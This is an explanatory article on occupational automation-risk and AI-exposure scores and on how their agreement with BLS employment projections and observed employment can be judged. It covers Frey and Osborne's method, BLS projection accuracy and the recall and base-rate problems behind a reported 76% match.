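# Checking automation-risk predictions against employment: what agreement and disagreement with official projections can show

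## What does an automation-risk score claim, and what can it be checked against?

An automation-risk score, or more generally an exposure score, is a number that researchers give an occupation to express the extent to which machines could do its work. A score from 0 to 1 is called an automation probability if it represents the chance that machines could take over the whole occupation. Policymakers, businesses and journalists use these scores to judge which jobs are in danger, and researchers often check them against government job forecasts or later employment. The scores differ considerably in meaning, which affects what such a check can show.

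To score occupations, researchers need a list of them and a description of each. In the United States, the list comes from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which sorts paid work into numbered groups. The finest groups are roughly 800 detailed occupations with six-digit codes, such as 13-2011 for accountants and auditors and 41-2011 for cashiers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts the workers in each. The descriptions come from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It contains about 20,000 task descriptions, each specific to one occupation, and uses surveys of workers and experts to rate occupations on a common set of traits. On the scale for manual dexterity, for example, a low level corresponds to screwing in a light bulb and a high level to open-heart surgery. O\*NET was not designed to measure automation, so researchers always have to translate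 its information about workers' tasks and traits into estimates of what machines could do.

### How Frey and Osborne built their scores

The best-known of these translations is in *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they first read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, "conditional on the availability of big data". They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, giving a 1 if they thought every one of an occupation's tasks could be automated and a 0 otherwise. Of the 70, 37 got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants, and 33 got a 0, including physicians, clergy, waiters and economists.

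They then picked nine O\*NET traits to represent three kinds of work they expected to stay hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence.

A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns a flexible relationship from examples, linked the traits to the labels. For each occupation it estimates a hidden value *f* from the nine traits, relying most on the labelled occupations with similar traits, and converts *f* into a probability:

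P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives 0.5, and an *f* of 2.75 gives about 0.94. Frey and Osborne ran the classifier over all 702 occupations for which they had data, including the 70 they had labelled themselves. Recreational therapists scored lowest, at 0.0028, and telemarketers highest, at 0.99. Frey and Osborne classed occupations scoring above 0.7 as high risk. These occupations accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, a figure that depends heavily on the cut-off.

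Accountants received a score of 0.94, which is the probability, judging by the 70 labelled examples, that an occupation with those nine traits should be labelled 1. It is not the share of accountants whom machines will replace, or the chance of replacement per year. The classifier falls back towards 0.5 for any occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones, so a value near 0.5 does not necessarily mean "half automatable".

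Frey and Osborne write that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their 47% figure covers jobs that are potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also suggest reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", on which high-scoring occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

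Many readers took away the stronger version. According to *Oops* (2022), a commentary from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, the two had estimated that 47% of US jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years". Four years earlier, in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) had objected, "Our study wasn't even a prediction". That description fits their section on limitations, but it fits the sentence about the timeline less well.

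### The trouble with the labels

All 702 probabilities derive from 70 judgements, and the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) argue in *Behind the headline number* that some of those judgements are poor. Their main example is the label for accountants and auditors. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for the occupation, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes in operations. It is hard to see how the equipment of 2013 could have done all of them. Coelli and Borland also argue that AI will not take over interpreting information, though language models have since weakened that argument. They object to the condition about big data as well, because it let the labellers assume that the information was already there, when collecting it is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled 1, 12 rate average or higher in O\*NET for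 "getting information".

If fine handwork makes a job harder to automate, occupations that need a lot of it should get lower automation probabilities, but they get higher ones. Frey and Osborne's average rating for manual dexterity is 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland found that none of the three perception and manipulation traits was clearly related to the hand labels, but all three were positively related to the final probabilities.

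Some of this arises because manual occupations tend to need less originality and persuasion, which raises their probabilities. When Coelli and Borland entered all nine traits together in a simpler model of the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped work lowered the odds of a label of 1, while finger dexterity and, unexpectedly, negotiation raised them. So the raw correlations overstate the fault. But a real bottleneck should block automation whatever the other traits are, and it is unclear whether the classifier can represent that.

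Coelli and Borland also reject the timeline. Frey and Osborne took the bunching of probabilities near 0 and 1 as a sign of two waves of automation with a plateau between them. But a logistic formula fitted to a nearly even split of ones and zeros would produce much the same bunching without any waves.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and several hundred readers of a news website which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. On average the roboticists marked 29.0 occupations, the AI researchers 31.1 and the lay readers 36.5. The original labels marked 37, which is closer to lay opinion than to expert opinion, even though they were based on the equipment of 2013, a stricter standard than Walsh's two decades of further progress. The gap is modest, though, and experts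 relabelling the list might well keep a large majority of the 37.

### Scores for tasks and scores from use

Later researchers mostly stopped asking whether a whole occupation could be automated. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that 9% of US jobs were at risk, instead of 47%. Osborne and Frey objected that this model also used workers' sex, education and income, which implies that a taxi driver's job is harder to automate if the driver has a doctorate. Coelli and Borland attribute most of the gap between the estimates to the survey's 39 broad occupational groups, which blur the differences between occupations.

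Scores for language models, the technology behind chatbots, usually start from single tasks. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a guide dated August 2026, describes the main ones. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock asked whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half, and combined the answers into a score for each occupation. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents how far ten applications of AI relate to the abilities occupations require. Neither score is a probability that an occupation disappears. If a machine could do nine of an occupation's ten equally important tasks, the occupation would get a 0 under Frey and Osborne's labelling rule but 0.9 in a score that counts tasks.

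Both of these scores are theoretical, meaning that they rate what AI could do. BLS notes that the theoretical scores it uses assume capabilities no later than mid-2023. Observed exposure instead counts what people are seen doing with AI. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, starts from the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and checks which of them appear in actual use. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

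Usage data is weak evidence because a platform's customers don't represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. A low score may therefore mean that AI doesn't help with the work, or only that the people who do it don't use that platform.

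### From "a machine could do this" to fewer jobs

Even if a score is right about the technology, firms and workers still have to adopt it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities of their occupation and asked which ones they did with generative AI. Exposure accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Adoption in clerical work was lower than its exposure would suggest, perhaps because of rules on compliance and data privacy. No task reached 70% adoption among the workers who do it, so people with nearly the same job differ widely in whether they use AI.

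Automation also depends on cost, since a machine that can do a job won't replace the worker if it costs more. Frey and Osborne cite research finding that cotton production mechanised first in Britain in the eighteenth century because wages there were high relative to the price of capital. Law and public resistance can also hold a technology back for years, and Frey and Osborne left both out of their estimates. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* reports that, in a reappraisal ten years later, they expected firms to keep a human in the loop for most uses because generative AI systems still produce false information.

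When firms do adopt the technology, a job may change instead of disappearing, as a machine takes over some tasks and the worker spends more time on others. Frey and Osborne's probabilities leave this out by design, since they refer only to full automation.

Employment also depends on demand for what the occupation produces, because it equals output multiplied by the labour needed per unit. If AI halves the labour per unit, half the jobs go if output stays the same, but none go if lower prices or better quality double the output. The technology itself can also create demand. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that BLS expects employment of data scientists to grow by 35% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of the need for AI systems, although computer-related occupations are among the heaviest users of AI.

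New kinds of work also appear, but Frey and Osborne excluded them by holding the mix of jobs fixed as of 2010. Walsh notes that trade, ageing and retirement also change employment, independently of automation. An occupation can therefore grow despite a high score, or shrink despite a low one, without the score being wrong about the technology.

### Four yardsticks

Researchers can compare a score with expert labels, with other scores, with official projections or with observed employment.

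Frey and Osborne tested their classifier against expert labels. They trained it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The average AUC was 0.894. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the final scores, 30 of the 37 occupations labelled 1 score above the 0.7 cut-off, as do two of the 33 labelled 0.

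This is good evidence that the labels follow a pattern in the nine traits, but not that the labels are right. If the labellers had consistently overrated what machines can do, the classifier would have learned the error and the AUC would have been just as high. Frey and Osborne acknowledge this by using separate notation for the hand label and the true label, and they say that one can judge the true label only once an occupation has been computerised. The test does not involve employment, because neither the traits nor the labels include past or future job counts. Frey and Osborne use the 2010 employment figures only afterwards, to turn the probabilities into the 47%.

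The test has little to do with outcomes, as the example of waiters shows. The labellers gave waiters a 0 and the classifier gave them 0.94, which counts as a mistake when the labels are the standard. Osborne and Frey present the 0.94 as a success because a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016. The chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is little evidence of how many waiters there will be.

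Comparing two scores is most useful when they disagree, because then at least one is inaccurate or they measure different things. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) reports that when three AI models rated identical tasks by the same rules, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Agreement is harder to interpret because scores share inputs. For example, Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had already rated as feasible. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) finds that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely capture how much cognitive work an occupation involves, so the two could agree while measuring little that is specific to AI.

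An official projection is a government estimate of future employment in each occupation. BLS projects the labour force and the wider economy first, then industries, then occupations, so its figures account for demand and demographics, which exposure scores ignore. Scores can be compared with these projections now, whereas the actual outcome won't be known for ten years. But the projections are also forecasts, so a match shows only that two predictions agree. The two may not be independent, because BLS has used the Felten scores, and later the Eloundou scores, to choose which occupations to examine for effects of generative AI.

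Only observed employment records what actually happened, but it also reflects causes other than automation. Coelli and Borland, who tested the 2013 probabilities this way, therefore asked whether high-scoring occupations had grown more slowly than low-scoring ones, not whether 47% of jobs had gone. They also asked whether the scores added anything to older measures of how routine an occupation is. That is a reasonable test of a claim about technical potential, provided that nothing else was affecting the high-scoring occupations at the same time, but often something was. For example, Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cites a widely discussed paper on young workers in exposed jobs, whose authors now link the declines before 2024 to the wider economy and not to AI.

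Employment figures for any particular year also cannot disprove an estimate of what machines could do over "some unspecified number of years." Frey and Osborne's "perhaps a decade or two" gives a date to check, but only a rough one, between 2023 and 2033.

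## How do official projections treat new technology, and how accurate have they been?

What researchers can learn from comparing an automation-risk score with official projections depends on how BLS accounts for new technology and how accurate its past projections have been. BLS publishes new ten-year projections every year, covering detailed occupations in about 300 industries.

### From the labour force to the occupation

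BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes six steps that lead from the whole economy to individual occupations. BLS first multiplies the expected population of each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the share likely to work or look for work, which gives the labour force. A macroeconomic model then projects total output and employment. BLS divides the output among consumers, businesses, government and foreign buyers, and calculates how much each industry must produce to supply these buyers and other industries. It then estimates the hours of work each industry will need from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend, and converts the hours into jobs.

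The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations. BLS does this with the National Employment Matrix, a large table of industries and occupations that gives the staffing pattern of each industry, meaning the share of its jobs that each occupation holds. Projected employment in an occupation is then a sum over all industries:

employment in occupation *o* = Σᵢ (employment in industry *i* × share of occupation *o* in industry *i*)

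For example, flight attendants held 25.8% of the jobs in scheduled air transportation in 2019. If nothing else changed, 1,000 more jobs in that industry would mean 258 more flight attendants.

Atalay's 2020 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, illustrates the formula with an economy of two industries. Manufacturing and services each employ half of all workers. Half of the manufacturing workers have production jobs, and none of the service workers do, so production jobs make up 25% of employment. If manufacturing shrinks to 20% of employment and its staffing pattern stays the same, production jobs fall to 10%. If analysts also expect machines to reduce the production share within manufacturing from 50% to 40%, production jobs fall to 8% of employment. Most of that fall comes from manufacturing's decline, which an exposure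 score doesn't measure.

BLS economists decide how staffing patterns will change by studying past data, scholarly articles, news stories and outside projections, and by interviewing experts. They make most of their judgements about particular technologies at this step. The time trend in the industry step also carries forward past productivity gains, whatever caused them.

BLS designed its macroeconomic model to reach full employment in the final year. A technology can therefore move jobs between industries and occupations in these projections, but it can't leave a large part of the workforce without jobs. This means the projections can't help predict whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

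### What BLS assumes about technology

BLS assumes that technology will progress in line with historical experience, according to its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, dated 27 August 2026. It adjusts for a new technology "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". The projections describe what BLS would expect if its assumptions held and are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". BLS considers its technology assumption generally good, partly because employers and workers take time to fit new tools into their work, but it acknowledges that AI may bring faster progress than in the past.

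Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, describe how their agency adjusted its projection for photographic process workers in the early 2000s. Past data did not yet show a decline, but digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS overrode the trend and projected that employment would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. It actually fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS got the direction right but projected only about a third of the actual decline.

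BLS made no adjustment for truck drivers. Many people in the 2010s expected autonomous vehicles to replace them, but BLS thought regulation and safety concerns would delay any effect. Employment of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS chose both examples itself, so they are weak evidence of how often its judgement is right. They do show that an agency that waits for convincing evidence will avoid many false alarms but will be late or too cautious when a technology spreads fast. Machovec and colleagues write that the methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change".

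### How AI entered the projections

The same article explains how BLS treated AI in its projections for 2023–33, using information available in June 2024. For each occupation, the analysts asked what AI could do, what might slow its adoption, and whether demand for the work would grow enough to offset the labour saved.

The projections often depended on expected demand. BLS expected AI to make software developers more productive, but it projected 17.9% growth in their employment, against 4.0% for all occupations, because it also expected cheaper software and new AI systems to create more work for them. It projected 17.1% growth for personal financial advisors, although automated advice services already compete with them, because it expected an ageing population to keep wanting human advice. One survey found that only 5.9% of users of automated advice services were in their sixties or older.

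Where BLS expected AI to reduce demand, it projected small changes in employment. It projected growth of 1.2% for paralegals and declines of 3.9% for credit analysts, 4.4% for insurance claims adjusters and 5.0% for customer service representatives. The largest projected decline in the case studies was 9.2%, for the 10,500 people who appraise damaged cars for insurers. Researchers who label an occupation "at risk" usually mean a larger loss than 5% in ten years.

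BLS published the latest set, *Employment Projections* (2026), on 27 August 2026 together with the AI exposure categories. It projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in 2015–25. The total depends heavily on the projected labour force, and BLS assumes that nearly everyone who wants work will have it, so the slowdown is not an estimate of the jobs lost to AI.

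The effects of AI are easier to see in the projected mix of jobs. BLS writes that it considered AI agents as well as language models, and that most of its AI-related changes concern computing, the arts and media, business, sales, office work and legal services. Some of these changes adjust or remove factors from earlier years. Between the 2023–33 and 2025–35 sets, projected growth for all occupations fell by half a percentage point. It fell from 6.9% to 5.5% for business and financial occupations and from 3.7% to 2.9% for legal occupations, but stayed at 6.8% for architecture and engineering. Projected growth was 11.7% for computer occupations in the earlier set and 7.3% for the slightly broader computer and mathematical group in the later one. One would expect this pattern if BLS had become more cautious about the occupations most exposed to AI, though other revisions may have contributed.

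BLS also expects AI to add jobs in its new projections. It expects employment to grow by 25.1% in the industry that runs computing infrastructure, and by 9.8% in utilities, partly because data centres need electricity. Office and administrative support has the weakest outlook of the 22 major occupational groups and is expected to decline by 4.0%.

### The record in BLS's own evaluations

BLS evaluates its ten-year projections after the period ends. It compares them with a "naive" projection, in which each occupation keeps its share of total employment, because every comparable set of projections from other sources derives in some way from its own. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* covers 2014–24, and earlier editions cover 2006–16, 2008–18 and 2012–22.

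| Period | Projected average growth | Actual average growth | Direction right | BLS's error | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 78% of occupations | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% of occupations | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% of groups | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% of groups | 19.6 | 21.1 |

The two error columns add up, over all detailed occupations, the gaps in percentage points between projected and actual shares of employment.

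The figures for direction look good partly because most occupations grow in most decades. In 2014–24, 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so someone who predicted growth for every group would have been right for 82% of them. BLS expected two of the 22 to shrink, and four did. It was less accurate at identifying which occupations would grow faster than average. It was right 57% of the time for 2006–16 and 52% for 2008–18, which is not much better than tossing a coin if about half of occupations grow faster than average.

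BLS's total error was between 4% and 8% smaller than that of the naive projection in each period, and its projections were closer for 56% to 61% of detailed occupations. This advantage is consistent but small, given that the naive method uses no knowledge of the labour market. Changes in how occupations are classified make the comparison less exact, and made it impossible for 81 of 840 occupations between 2006 and 2016.

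Projections of total employment growth were off by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. BLS attributes much of this error to recessions and recoveries, which it does not try to predict. Errors this large matter when a check sorts occupations into growing and declining, because a boom can turn a small projected decline into growth. Projected total growth also affects how many occupations BLS expects to shrink. When average growth is 10.8%, an occupation's growth has to be almost 11 points below average before it declines, compared with 3.5 points in the 2025–35 projections. Newer projections can therefore include more declining occupations even if BLS's view of technology hasn't changed.

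Industry projections are another source of error, because the formula carries a mistake about an industry over to every occupation in it. For 2012–22, BLS expected employment in manufacturing, the information sector and the federal government to fall, but it rose in all three. BLS also expected mining employment to grow slightly, but it fell.

### Did BLS underestimate fast declines?

Atalay removed the error in total growth by looking at each occupation's share of the workforce. He compared the growth BLS had projected for 100 fairly broad occupations over 2010–20 with their actual growth by 2019. The projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in growth between occupations, up from 16.3% for 2000–10. BLS correctly projected growth in many medical occupations and decline in much of production work. Atalay notes that prediction is harder for the finer, six-digit occupations, the ones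 that most exposure scores cover.

Some of the misses were large. In 2010, BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half. BLS also underestimated the decline of statistical assistants and of people who operate communications equipment. Software could take over all of these jobs, but BLS underestimated growth in animal care and mathematical work too, so the misses don't necessarily show that it is slow to recognise automation.

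The explanation is partly statistical. In Atalay's data, each extra percentage point of projected growth went with about 1.08 points of actual growth, so the differences BLS foresaw were about the right size on average. But given this slope and the 25.6%, the projected growth rates must have been less than half as spread out as the actual ones. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, similarly finds that the mix of jobs has changed two to three times as much as BLS projected. Sensible forecasts vary less than outcomes because nobody can foresee everything. The steepest declines will therefore nearly always be steeper than projected, whether or not technology caused them, and anyone who picks out fast declines afterwards will find that BLS underestimated most of them.

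A fairer test is whether BLS was too optimistic about occupations that someone had identified in advance as automatable. Atalay's data suggest that it was. When he added Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the BLS projections, together they accounted for 33.9% of the variation. Among occupations with the same BLS projection, those with a probability of 1 grew about 16 percentage points less over the nine years than those with a probability of 0. BLS therefore seems to have underestimated the effect of something the probabilities reflect. That may not be automation alone, since the probabilities are closely correlated with how routine an occupation is, and routine work also declines for other reasons.

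Office work shows the same pattern. Its share of employment fell by 1.58 percentage points in 2012–22, and the BLS projection was off by 1.13 points. In 2014–24 the share fell by 2.07 points and the error was 1.44. BLS thus appears to have anticipated less than a third of the shift in both periods. Its projection for production work was much more accurate, with an error of only 0.06 points in 2012–22, when the share fell by 0.60. BLS therefore underestimated the decline in office work, which now has the weakest outlook of any group, but not every decline in routine work.

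### Are the projections better than a ruler?

BLS's naive projection is easy to beat because it ignores trends. The share of production workers fell from 8.2% to 6.1% between 2000 and 2019, and anyone extending the trend in earlier figures would have expected a further fall. A harder test is whether BLS's projections are more accurate than an extension of past trends.

Bishop and Carter, of Cornell University, found that BLS's projections from the early 1970s, which extended past changes in occupational shares, "proved remarkably accurate". This is a reason to take extrapolation seriously. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a history by the BLS official then in charge of the projections, concludes that the agency had projected broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time.

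The economist Maxim Massenkoff directly compared the projections with trends in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?*, using the career guide in which BLS has published job outlooks since the 1940s. According to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money featuring Massenkoff, he ranked occupations by their projected growth in outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s. Over the following two decades, the top third grew by 57% and the bottom third by 12%. The ranking clearly separated faster-growing occupations from slower-growing ones, but a poor outlook was not a reliable sign of decline, since even the bottom third grew on average.

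According to the podcast, BLS's outlooks add value even after allowing for extrapolation, but Anthropic, where Massenkoff now works, writes that the government's forecasts "have added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends". Both can be true if the gain is small. The evidence is also old. Before 1960, BLS based its outlooks mainly on informed judgement, and BLS's *Employment Projections* (2021), a chapter of its methods handbook, dates the present basic method to the late 1970s. Massenkoff's results are therefore better evidence of how persistent occupational trends are than of how well BLS now judges a new technology.

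An exposure score can agree with a projection that mainly continues past trends even if the score contains no information about AI. Clerical employment, for example, has been shrinking for decades, so a score that ranks clerical work as highly exposed to AI will agree with a projection that mainly continues the decline.

### What a projection is good for as a yardstick

A projection is a reasonable baseline for what will happen if AI spreads at the pace of earlier technologies. It has been better at ranking broad occupations than at predicting how much they will grow or shrink. As a substitute for the outcome, it is weak. Atalay's 25.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51 between projected and actual growth, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose that a score, reversed so that high values mean low exposure, has a correlation of *a* with the projections,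 and the projections have a correlation of *b* with the outcomes. The correlation between the score and the outcomes can then lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *b* at 0.51, even a score that matched the projections very closely, with a correlation of 0.8, could have a correlation with outcomes anywhere between −0.11 and 0.92. If the score added no predictive information to the BLS projections, its correlation with outcomes would be about 0.4. A close match is therefore mildly encouraging, but the score could still be useless for predicting employment.

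A mismatch between a risk score and BLS's projections is also hard to interpret, because the projections may be wrong. If AI changes work faster than earlier technologies did, BLS's assumption about the pace of progress will be wrong, and its projections will probably be least accurate for the occupations most exposed to AI. A score that correctly identified those occupations would disagree with the projections most about them, even though that is where the score would be most useful.

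## How is agreement measured, and what does a 76% match show?

The measured agreement between automation scores and employment projections can depend heavily on how researchers summarize several hundred pairs of numbers. *Being Automated or Not?* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared its own automation probabilities with BLS's projections for 2020–30. Of 29 occupations that BLS expected to lose the most jobs, 76% had a probability above 0.5. Xu and colleagues took this as support for their method, but chance alone could produce most of that agreement.

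### How Xu and colleagues scored occupations

Like Frey and Osborne, Xu and colleagues started from expert labels and trained a program to extend them. They took the labels from two earlier studies, one of them Frey and Osborne's, and dropped some nearly duplicate occupations. That left 112 occupations, half labeled "automated" and half "non-automated".

Frey and Osborne had described each occupation by nine ratings. Xu and colleagues instead converted the text of O\*NET's task descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar content. They then built a graph, or network, with 13,222 links between 910 occupations and 135 skills. A graph neural network repeatedly blends each occupation's numbers with those of its skills, and each skill's numbers with those of its occupations, so information passes between occupations that share skills, including the 798 without a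 label. The last step turns each occupation's numbers into a probability that the occupation belongs with the automated examples.

Xu and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the labelled occupations to test the network, and report an accuracy of 0.9091. This and their other test figures fit a test set of only 11 occupations, with 10 classified correctly. The network recognised seven of the eight automated occupations and all three non-automated ones. One more mistake would have cut the accuracy to 82%.

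The best older method Xu and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 0.8571. Its figures fit 24 correct answers out of 28, so they seem to have tested the methods on different sets of occupations. A method that is right 86% of the time would get at least 10 out of 11 right in about half of such tests, so the result is little evidence that the network is better. The test also measures agreement with expert labels rather than with employment, which is why the comparison with BLS matters.

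### What the 76% counts

For this comparison, Xu and colleagues assumed that employment would fall in any occupation with a probability above 0.5. Since 76% of 29 is 22, their result fills one column of a two-by-two table:

| | On the BLS list | Not on the list | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | 22 | not reported | not reported |
| Probability of 0.5 or below | 7 | not reported | not reported |
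| Total | 29 | 881 | 910 |

The totals are approximate, because O\*NET splits some BLS occupations into several.

The 76% is the recall, the share of declining occupations that the score had labelled at risk. Recall doesn't measure false alarms. A program that gave every occupation a probability of 0.6 would have a recall of 100% and would be useless. Precision, the share of labelled occupations that decline, does reflect false alarms. Calculating it requires the whole top row of the table, but Xu and colleagues report only the first cell.

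They also don't report how many of the 910 occupations have a probability above 0.5. Without this base rate, nobody can tell how many matches to expect by chance. Coelli and Borland report that 57% of the occupations in Frey and Osborne's data score above 0.5. If the share were the same among the 910 occupations, a random sample of 29 would include about 16.5 such occupations on average. If the share were 70%, it would include about 20.

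A random selection of 29 occupations would include 22 or more declining ones about 3% of the time at a base rate of 57%, and about 32% of the time at 70%. The 76% match is therefore either moderate evidence that the scores pick out declining occupations or almost none, depending on the base rate, which Xu and colleagues did not report. Even the 3% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the calculation treats the 29 occupations as unrelated. Many declining occupations are similar kinds of office work, so a method that gives one of them a high probability will probably do the same for the others.

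The missing number would also show how informative the label is, because of a simple relationship:

precision ÷ share of all occupations that decline = recall ÷ share of all occupations labelled

Both sides of the equation equal the chance that a labelled occupation declines divided by the chance that an average one does. With a recall of 76%, this ratio is 1.33 if 57% of occupations have the label and 1.08 if 70% do.

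The 76% can also be compared with the recall of a very simple rule. The current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* covers 2025–35 and lists 30 occupations, including 14 in office and administrative support, four in production and three in sales. Labelling every occupation in these three groups at risk would give a recall of 70%, using only the first two digits of the occupation code. Xu and colleagues used an earlier list, but this result suggests that a recall in the seventies doesn't require a neural network.

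Some of the 22 matches may reflect labels used to train the model rather than predictions. BLS expected cashiers to lose more jobs than any other occupation in 2020–30, and Frey and Osborne had labelled cashiers as automatable. If cashiers were among the 112 training examples, a high probability for them would mostly reflect that label.

### What a list of the largest declines leaves out

BLS ranks this list by the number of jobs lost, which favours large occupations. Retail salespersons are on the current list because BLS expects the occupation to lose 14,000 jobs, only 0.3% of its 4.0 million. BLS expects employment of telephone operators to fall by 27.6%, but they are not on the list because that is only 1,000 jobs. The smallest loss on the list is 13,200 jobs, so an occupation with fewer jobs than that would not appear even if it lost all of them.

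The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also ranks occupations by percentage decline, and only five occupations on its current *Fastest declining occupations* list are also on its list of largest declines in number of jobs. File clerks, who had the highest probability among the occupations that Xu and colleagues newly scored, are only on the percentage list. BLS expects their employment to fall by 15.8%, but the loss of 12,000 jobs is slightly too small for the other list. The same scores could therefore have very different recall against the two rankings.

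Neither ranking includes growing occupations, so neither can be used to test the assumption that a probability above 0.5 leads to decline. That would require checking how many of all the occupations above 0.5 BLS expects to grow. Precision calculated from the list of 29 would be too low because the list leaves out every smaller decline. If 57% of the 910 occupations, or about 519, were above 0.5, precision could not exceed 6% even if all 29 were among them. A fair calculation would use the complete projections, which covered 790 occupations in the 2020–30 set.

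Another problem with that set is that its starting year, 2020, was a recession year. BLS projected that total employment would grow by 7.7%, and attributed 6.0 percentage points of that to recovery from the pandemic. It expected employment of motion picture projectionists to grow by 70.5%, the fastest of any occupation, because cinemas had closed in 2020. Its previous four sets had all projected a decline for projectionists, because digital projectors need less attention than film projectors. A score that rated projectionists as highly automatable would have disagreed with the 2020–30 projection for reasons unrelated to technology.

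### Two cut-offs in one study

The check uses a different cut-off from the study's main result. To estimate how many occupations are at risk, Xu and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.69, saying they followed Frey and Osborne, who had used 0.7. This classifies 230 of the 910 occupations (25.3%) as at risk. They call the figure reasonable because it lies between earlier estimates of about 50% and 9%.

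The 25.3% depends heavily on whether the cut-off is 0.70 or 0.69. The highest probability among the newly scored occupations is 0.7002, for file clerks, and the next is 0.6968, for real estate brokers, so file clerks would be the only newly scored occupation left at a cut-off of 0.70. Even if all 112 labelled occupations were among the 230, the other 118 would be newly scored occupations with probabilities between 0.69 and 0.7002.

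Xu and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.69 to 0.5 for the comparison with BLS, so the 76% match doesn't test the at-risk label that produced the 25.3%. They could have counted how many of the 29 declining occupations scored above 0.69. Only a quarter of all occupations do, so chance would produce about seven matches. Fifteen matches at that cut-off would have been much stronger evidence than 22 at 0.5.

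In *From Occupations to Tasks*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a language model, on tasks that five experts had labelled. They found that machines could take over more than half of the tasks in 244 of 974 occupations (25.1%), and wrote that the agreement between this share and their earlier result made the estimate more robust. But two studies can label the same share of occupations as automatable without labelling the same occupations. Real estate brokers had the second-highest probability among the occupations newly scored in 2022, yet they were among the ten least automatable in the later study.

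### Precision and false alarms

Suppose 20 of 100 occupations decline, and two scores each label 15 of those 20 as at risk. Score A labels 30 occupations as at risk in total, and score B labels 70.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations labelled at risk | 30 | 70 |
| Of these, occupations that decline | 15 | 15 |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 50% | 21% |
| False-positive rate | 19% | 69% |

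The false-positive rate is the share of non-declining occupations that a score labels at risk. For score A, it is 15 of 80. Both scores have the same recall, but an occupation labelled by score A has a one-in-two chance of declining. Score B's label is almost uninformative, because the occupations it labels are little more likely to decline than occupations overall, of which 20% decline.

Precision depends on how common decline is, so a precision measured on one set of occupations doesn't apply to a set where decline is more or less common. Walsh reports a precision of 94%, a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 6% for Frey and Osborne's classifier on the 70 hand-labelled occupations, more than half of which had a label of 1. If only 100 of 1,000 occupations declined, a score with the same recall and false-positive rate would correctly predict decline for 81 of them and wrongly predict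 it for 54 others, giving a precision of 60%.

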